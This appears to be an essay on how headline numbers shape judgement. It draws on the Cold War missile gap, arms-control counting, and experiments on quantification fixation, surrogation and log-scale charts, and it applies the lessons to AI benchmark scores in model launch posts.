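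Analysts could follow Soviet test flights fairly well, but they knew almost nothing about production or deployment. The available evidence suggested a small programme. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but the Soviets had made only 15 when the panel met again that August. A working group then checked about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen a workforce on that scale.

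Most agencies decided that they had not looked in the right places. American spy planes had never covered large parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended in May 1960 when the Soviets shot one down. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but huge, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor, but American analysts did not know this. The Soviets went on testing the big rocket, which the analysts took as a sign that they would deploy it widely.

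With so little direct evidence, each agency relied on assumptions about Soviet aims. For the CIA's August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, analysts tried to work out how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy America's bomber bases. The answers varied so much with the assumptions that they were useless as a forecast, so the analysts described three possible programmes, with 400, 700 and 200 launchers by mid-1963. The CIA's director chose 400. The Air Force chose 700 because it believed the Soviets wanted outright military superiority rather than just deterrence. The Army and Navy chose 200. The Army argued that finding no launch sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

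The Soviets had 91 launchers in mid-1963, so even the lowest forecast was more than twice the real number. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made better estimates of the ICBM programme, which suggests that American assumptions contributed more to the error than the lack of evidence did.

Each service also had an interest in its own estimate. A high estimate of Soviet forces supported the case for more Air Force missiles and bombers, while a low one presumably left more money for the other services. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August estimate and say they advanced the services' short-term interests. But the Army had as much to gain from a low number as the Air Force had from a high one, and the Army's number was closer to the truth. Knowing who benefits from a figure is a reason to check it, but doesn't show whether it is right.

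Sherman Kent chaired the board that drafted the estimates. In a February 1961 note, reproduced in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970), he wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that analysts would "prefer to pass over it completely". They felt they had to give a number anyway, because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer.

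### The gap in the 1960 election

John F. Kennedy had taken up the issue two years before he ran for president. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964, when the Soviets would have "several times as many" missiles as the United States. He did not think that missiles were all that mattered. He proposed a "deterrent ratio" with six factors, and argued that the two sides would remain in stalemate only as long as

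Soviet striking power + Soviet defences + American vulnerability ≤ American retaliatory power + American defences + Soviet vulnerability

Kennedy admitted that the formula was oversimplified. It also has no units, so nobody could calculate either side of it. Missile counts were much easier to compare.

By October 1960 Kennedy was using a simpler argument. In *Speech of Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention, Miami Beach, FL* (1960), he cited the administration's own testimony and told veterans that the Soviets would soon be "outproducing us 2 to 3 to 1". He didn't say in what, but he probably meant missiles. He promised crash programmes for the submarine-launched Polaris and the land-based Minuteman, which would "eventually close the missile gap". His first recommendation, however, was to protect American bombers and missiles from surprise attack, which was good advice regardless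 of how many missiles the Soviets had. More than 90% of the retaliatory force operated from bases whose location the Soviets knew.

The Arms Control Association accuses Kennedy of consistently misdescribing the trend and of preferring the Air Force's figures to what officials told him. It also concedes that the intelligence agencies had given him numbers they later had to lower. This is a strong defence of Kennedy, since on election day the CIA was still forecasting 150 launchers for the following summer.

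The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. In June 1959 CIA analysts accepted his claim that mass production had begun.

### What the photographs showed

An American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960. They showed no missile sites, but a mission in December photographed one, and by the following summer analysts had identified two ICBM complexes. They had also detected tests of two smaller missiles, so the larger ICBM might never be deployed in large numbers. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had meanwhile told his handlers that the ICBM programme was practically nonexistent.

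The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a now declassified special estimate that the agencies issued on 21 September, put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States. For the low figure, analysts assumed a few launchers at the test range and perhaps one other site. They allowed for undiscovered sites in the high figure because they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas. Even 10 was more than the four launchers that the CIA's historians later counted, but the new forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125 launchers, was accurate.

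The Air Force still insisted that the Soviets had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963. The public learned of the lower estimate within four days, when the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to popularise the idea of a missile gap, reported that the maximum had fallen from about 200 to well under 50.

### What the missile count left out

In the September estimate, analysts still judged that the Soviet Union could attack both Western Europe and the United States. They credited it with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, so West Germans had no reason to feel safer. They also wrote that most of the Soviet ability to attack the United States lay in bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

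Kennedy's audiences heard far more about Soviet ICBMs than about bombers or submarines, although the Soviets had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1960. For the same date, the estimate of August 1960 lists 135 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers and 1,100 medium ones. It also lists four submarines with about two missiles each and nine with about six, or about 62 missiles in all, though these submarines had a limited capability.

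Concentrating on ICBMs was sensible because the United States had no defence against them and they threatened to destroy its bombers on the ground. Launchers were also a better unit to count than missiles. A launcher comes with fuel stores, guidance equipment and crew housing, so the number of launchers indicates how much of a working force exists. It doesn't measure readiness, however. In 1957 analysts expected about half of the first Soviet ICBMs to work properly, so ten launchers would deliver about five warheads in a first salvo. But a launcher that crews can reload within hours can fire more than one missile.

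Later forecasts were too low rather than too high. The CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities* concludes that the estimates of the 1960s understated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, while the United States had stopped at 1,054.

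### Three ways to count the same forces

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze the number of ICBM launchers for five years and capped launchers on submarines. It did not limit bombers or warheads, although the United States had begun in 1970 to deploy missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union tested similar missiles in 1973 and deployed them soon afterwards. The agreement counted an American submarine with 16 missiles as 16 launchers, even after the Navy replaced its single-target Polaris missiles with Poseidons. Each Poseidon carried about ten warheads, so the submarine could then strike some 160 targets.

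Which side was ahead therefore depended on what people counted. The third measure in the table is throw-weight, the load that a missile force can carry towards its targets. The figures are approximate and describe 1972:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Who was ahead | Who stressed it in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers on land and at sea | 1,710 | 2,043 | Soviet Union | Senator Henry Jackson |
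| Warheads, including bombs on aircraft | 5,700 | 2,500 | United States | Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser |
| Missile throw-weight | About half the Soviet total | About twice the American total | Soviet Union | Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators |

Kissinger defended the agreement by pointing out that warheads, not launchers, destroy targets. Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Nitze worried that the American lead in warheads was temporary, because the Soviets could put more warheads on missiles they already had. If each warhead and its share of the equipment weighed 800 pounds, for example, a missile that could lift 8,000 pounds could carry ten, and one that could lift 2,400 pounds could carry three.

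Nitze was right that heavy missiles gave the Soviets room to grow, but throw-weight ignores accuracy. A common rule of thumb for a warhead's power against a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is

lethality = *Y*^(2/3) / *CEP*²

Here *Y* is the explosive yield and *CEP* is the radius within which half the warheads land. Multiplying the yield by eight or halving the CEP makes a warhead four times as lethal. The Soviets needed large warheads partly because theirs were less accurate, so some of their advantage in throw-weight offset that inaccuracy.

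### Marshall's critique, and the case for counting

Andrew Marshall had argued in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), six years before the agreement, that no such tally measures military power. Marshall was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and later ran the Pentagon's office for comparing American and foreign forces. He defined military power as the ability of one country's forces to deal with another's in a particular situation. A list of divisions or missiles leaves out geography, bases and supplies. Forces of equal size can also differ in power, and Marshall cited 1940, when Germany rapidly defeated French and British forces about as large as its own. He doubted that countries could be ranked consistently by power, because country A might be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C.

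Marshall described two better methods. One was to draw lines on a map showing how far from home each country could keep a given number of units supplied. For the United States and China, the line where the two were equal ran surprisingly far inside Asia, even near India's northern border. The other was to work through many possible wars and compare how different forces would do in each. He admitted this was also unreliable, because analysts assumed both sides would fight equally well and had to decide how much each imaginary war should matter.

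He thought planners preferred tallies because they could match the enemy weapon for weapon and avoid such uncertain calculations. He called this habit the "symmetry syndrome" and saw it in arms control too. At a conference on surprise attack in 1958, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and bombers, while the Soviets wanted to monitor ground forces. Nobody proposed letting each side monitor the forces it feared most. Jackson's demand for equal limits fits the same pattern.

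Marshall also criticised analysts for treating the Soviet government as a single planner with a clear goal. He thought Soviet forces resulted from years of bargaining between rival parts of a bureaucracy. He did not discuss the missile gap in the paper, but this criticism applies to the Air Force's forecast, because the Air Force deduced the number of missiles from the assumption that the Soviet government wanted superiority.

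The main argument for simple counts is that governments can verify them. Two hostile countries could not have signed a treaty limiting the likely outcome of a war, because they would never have agreed on how to calculate it. They could agree to limit launchers because satellites could photograph silos, which took many months to build. The 1972 agreement relied on such surveillance and barred each side from deliberately obstructing it, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

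This is a good reason for a treaty to limit launchers, but not for judging the balance of power by them. The freeze limited the number of launchers but left both sides free to add warheads. The United States later deployed 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidons with about ten each, so 1,046 launchers carried some 6,600 warheads.

Later agreements also took warheads into account. Under the second agreement, signed in 1979 but never ratified, every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads counted as having them, whatever it carried. The START treaty of 1991 let inspectors check in person how many warheads selected missiles carried.

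## Experiments on how people read numbers

In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same facts in different forms and compare what people decide. No such comparison exists for the 1960 US election, in which voters heard far more about missiles than about bombers, so we can't tell how much that choice of measure mattered.

### Numbers against words and pictures

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had a five-star rating, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had a three-star rating. Half of the participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of participants chose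 Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation. People favour the option that is better on whichever attribute they see as a number. The usual effect size for a difference between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The table follows one option in each experiment (the values of *h* for the promotion and the in-person donation come from applying the formula to the percentages):

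| Decision | Participants | Chose the option when its stronger attribute was a number | Chose it when its weaker attribute was a number | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Hire a summer intern | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
| Pick a conference location | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.38 |
| Promote an engineer | 2,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% | 0.48 |
| Hire a worker, with a bonus at stake | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |
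| Direct a real donation, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% | 0.31 |
| Direct a real donation, national sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.62 |

The promotion experiment is the most useful for thinking about launch posts. Participants chose between two engineers, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay with the company. The researchers told them exactly what the words meant, for example that "almost certain" stood for 95%. When both likelihoods were given as numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance, compared with 32.7% when both were given in words, a difference small enough to be chance. The choice changed substantially only when one likelihood was given as a number and the other in words.

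Launch posts in 2025 contained hundreds of capability scores and no safety scores. If readers of these posts also give more weight to numbers than to words, a customer who weighs capability against safety will give capability too much weight. A regulator might instead take the capability scores as a measure of danger and give too little weight to safeguards that the developer describes only in words. A developer could avoid both problems by reporting capability and safety in the same form.

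Numbers seem to have this effect because they are easy to compare. In another experiment, 2,000 people chose between two plans for a park, one with greater benefits and one that was more efficient. With scores of 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the plan with greater benefits when benefit was shown as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. When the same scores were written as awkward fractions, 51/68 and 23/92, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the advantage of being shown as a number reversed slightly.

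In the national sample, doing better on a short mathematics test gave no detectable protection, and people who said they were comfortable with numbers were more susceptible. Each extra point on a six-point scale of comfort added about ten percentage points to an average effect of 30. Readers who are comfortable with benchmark tables may therefore be more easily swayed by them. But an engineer who knows how a benchmark works has subject knowledge that these participants lacked.

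### Scores with nothing to compare them to

The psychologist Christopher Hsee studied the related problem that some attributes are hard to judge on their own. As Chang and colleagues summarise his theory of evaluability, people can judge a value only if they have something to compare it with. It helps to see the options side by side, to know the range of possible values, or to have an innate sense of the scale, as people do for temperature.

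Someone unfamiliar with AI who reads that a model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 has nothing to compare the score with. Seeing a competitor's 7.8% next to it makes the score easy to judge, so whoever supplies the comparison has a good deal of influence over the reader. OpenAI's table for Astra paired scores from two different harnesses.

Quantification fixation also occurs when people see only one option. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues showed each of 1,000 people only one of the two hotels and asked whether they would book it. Showing the rating instead of the price as a number shifted bookings towards Luxe by 28 percentage points relative to Milton. Chang and colleagues conclude that ease of comparison should count as a fourth influence in Hsee's theory. People may neglect an attribute even when they have all the information they need to judge it, because a number is easier to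 use.

### When the measure replaces the goal

A company that wants satisfied customers may track their answers to a survey. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers come to treat the score as customer satisfaction itself. This differs from cheating, because a manager who cheats knows that the score no longer reflects how satisfied customers are.

In two experiments on pay, *Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found that managers were less prone to surrogation, which is treating a measure as the goal itself, when their pay depended on several measures of the goal. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), by the same researchers, found that people who had taken part in choosing a strategy were also less prone to it. Money makes surrogation worse, but according to *Surrogation: The Roles of Measurement and Cognitive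 Effort*, the mere presence of a measure is enough to cause it. The evidence suggests that surrogation takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

These results apply more directly to people inside an AI company than to readers of its announcements. A research team working towards a benchmark score is in much the same position as the managers in the experiments, as is a safety committee with a fixed threshold on a particular test. The findings suggest giving such groups several measures and involving them in deciding what the measures are for. Several measures would help less if they shared a flaw, as coding benchmarks with faulty tests might.

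An outside reader, who may never have known what a benchmark was for, cannot lose sight of it in the same way.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear chart and equal multiples on a logarithmic chart, such as METR's. Newspapers used both kinds for COVID-19 in 2020.

*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis et al., 2020) describes an April 2020 experiment in which 2,074 US residents saw a chart of the country's COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Participants had to say whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), by the same researchers, reports that 83.79% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 40.66% of the logarithmic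 group, which is a large effect (Cohen's *h* of about 0.93).

Guessing between the two weeks at random would give the right answer half the time, so the logarithmic chart probably misled people rather than just confusing them. The line was flattening, which on a logarithmic scale means a lower percentage growth rate, but many participants apparently took it to mean fewer new deaths. On a similar question about an invented disease, the researchers' regression results imply that 92% of people answered correctly with the linear chart and 10% with the logarithmic one. Yet the two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

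Participants also predicted what the total number of deaths, then 39,014, would be a week later. On average, the linear group predicted about 24,400 more deaths and the logarithmic group about 32,200. The actual increase was about 15,200, so both groups overestimated it, and the logarithmic group's figure was more than twice the actual increase.

One reader objected, in a comment on the researchers' summary, that all the questions concerned changes over a week or so, which are easy to see on a linear chart, and that a logarithmic chart might be better for judging whether growth is slowing. The researchers replied that they could not rule this out. The objection matters for METR's chart because people look at it mainly to learn whether progress is accelerating.

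The evidence that the scale changed people's attitudes is much weaker. Romano and colleagues report that the linear group was more worried about the health crisis and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed longer. In a plain comparison of the groups, the difference in worry has a *p*-value of 0.081, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The difference in preferred closure length is about two days, with a *p*-value of 0.46. It grows to 17 days, with a *p*-value of 0.014, only after the researchers adjust for other variables.

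Some of the variables adjusted for are participants' answers to the comprehension and prediction questions, which the charts had affected. Adjusting for something the treatment affected can create a misleading difference between groups that random assignment had made comparable. The unadjusted comparison is therefore more trustworthy, and it shows little difference between the groups.

*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) reports a Canadian experiment from the same month that randomly assigned 2,500 people to see a linear chart of cases, a logarithmic one or no chart. The three groups gave essentially the same answers about whether they supported stay-at-home orders and when they expected people to return to work. One reason may be that 54% already gave the orders the maximum score of 10, which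 left little room for a frightening chart to raise support. The researchers suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or seen many charts of both kinds.

The two experiments are compatible because a chart's scale can strongly affect what people think has happened without much changing what they want the government to do about it.

### The closest tests with AI

A limited search found no experiment in which people see benchmark scores or capability charts and then judge how dangerous AI is or when it will reach a given level. The closest is a study by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to one of three short texts about experts' predictions that AI would threaten jobs. The texts gave different years for this: 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry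 About Losing Jobs to AI* dates the survey to March 2024, so the earliest year was less than three years away.

People who read an earlier date were generally no more concerned about losing jobs, and no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three texts increased concern about unemployment compared with the control group, but did not change views on policy. The experiment tested a stated date rather than a score, and job losses rather than catastrophe. Still, many headline metrics alarm people mainly by implying that something will happen soon, so the result gives reason to doubt that a small change in a doubling time would affect public opinion much.

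Other experiments test how people generalise from one AI result to another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants tended to overestimate AI systems' performance relative to their own. They also expected a system's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence against this. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises further work from 2024. People who saw how another person did on one task could predict that person's performance on a different task fairly well, but they were bad at making the same prediction for a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI.

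Someone with these habits who sees a near-perfect score on very hard mathematics will probably expect the model to manage ordinary office work too. The same habits can also hide a danger, because a person who watches a model fail at a simple puzzle may conclude that it could not break into a computer network. Scores on different benchmarks do tend to rise together, and a capability index works only because they do, but it is a mistake to expect the link between abilities to be as tight as it is in people.

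Any direct test would also have to account for how researchers ask for risk estimates, because the answers depend on it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post, says that in a 2023 survey by that institute, a change of wording altered people's estimated probability of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. The same factor would turn an answer of 10% into one in 7.5 million. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that experts' forecasts also depend on how the question defines artificial general intelligence.

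*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* explains that even preferences between two simple options can reverse. People often choose one option, but when researchers ask them to fill in a missing number that would make the two equally good, their answer implies that they prefer the other. An experiment on headline metrics should therefore ask about risk in more than one way.

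### When a simple number is the better guide

The alternative to relying on a few numbers is often unaided judgement, which has a poor record. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians' predictions about people could be compared with those of simple statistical formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Most later comparisons have had similar results.

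A formula can predict better than an expert partly because it is consistent. Suppose a formula's predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.50. An expert uses the same information and, on average, gives it the same weight, but judges identical cases differently from day to day. If 60% of the variation in the expert's judgements comes from the information and the rest is random, their correlation with outcomes falls to 0.50 × √0.6, or about 0.39.

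In Chang and colleagues' hiring experiment, favouring numerical information helped participants slightly when it was the better predictor. Participants hired a worker and earned five cents for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They could see how the candidates had done in a mathematics game and in a game about judging angles. The mathematics score was the better predictor of trivia performance. Participants who saw it as a number earned 28 cents on average, while those who saw the angles score as a number earned 26.

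Researchers can check the kind of formula Meehl studied against known outcomes, such as which patients recovered. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that would show how much weight to give a benchmark score. Meehl's finding therefore supports using simple rules where predictions can be checked, such as whether maintainers will accept a model's code. It gives much less support to inferring from an exam score that a model could help a novice make a weapon.

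Expert judgement has little feedback on such questions either, and experts greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial.

People can also trust numerical methods too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. This is compatible with quantification fixation, because people may like a number as an input to their own decision and still object when a formula makes the decision for them.

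### From survey panels to readers of launch posts

Most of Chang and colleagues' participants were online volunteers who earned about 32 cents for a two-minute survey. A customer who skims a launch post may read it in much the same way, but a safety committee that spends weeks on a system card does not. None of these experiments tested groups whose members could argue with one another before deciding.

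The effect of numbers persisted when real money was involved, but bonuses were at most 40 cents and donations were $1. Chang and colleagues also advertised a vote on Facebook and Instagram to decide which charity would receive $1,000. Only 236 people took part, and the effect was similar in size to the earlier ones but fell just short of statistical significance. The stakes in all these experiments were far lower than in deciding whether to release a model.

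Participants in these experiments also chose only once, while many readers of launch posts see new scores every few weeks and may learn to discount them. If Sevi and colleagues are right that earlier exposure weakened the effect of their charts, a single launch score should have the most influence on newcomers, or when a developer introduces a measure that readers haven't seen before.

Even experts can misread charts. Romano and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experts had trouble with logarithmic scales. But experts may be less likely to change their overall view of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University about the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Their estimates of the risk rose by six percentage points on average. Among people moderately familiar with the subject, 39%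 raised their estimate, compared with 22% of those highly familiar with it. This is weak evidence about headline metrics, because the audience heard arguments as well as numbers and there was no comparison with people who did not attend.

A direct test would not be difficult. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which people answer questions about AI, read a briefing and answer again. Its briefings vary the wording used for AI systems, but researchers could instead vary the figures in a launch post. One version could give Astra's 99.9%, another its 62.7%, another both, and the last only a description in words. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, with the usual 5% test, each version needs

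*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *h*²

readers. For an *h* of 0.25, about the smallest effect in the table of choices above, that is about 250 readers per version, or 1,000 in all. At 32 cents each, they would cost $320.
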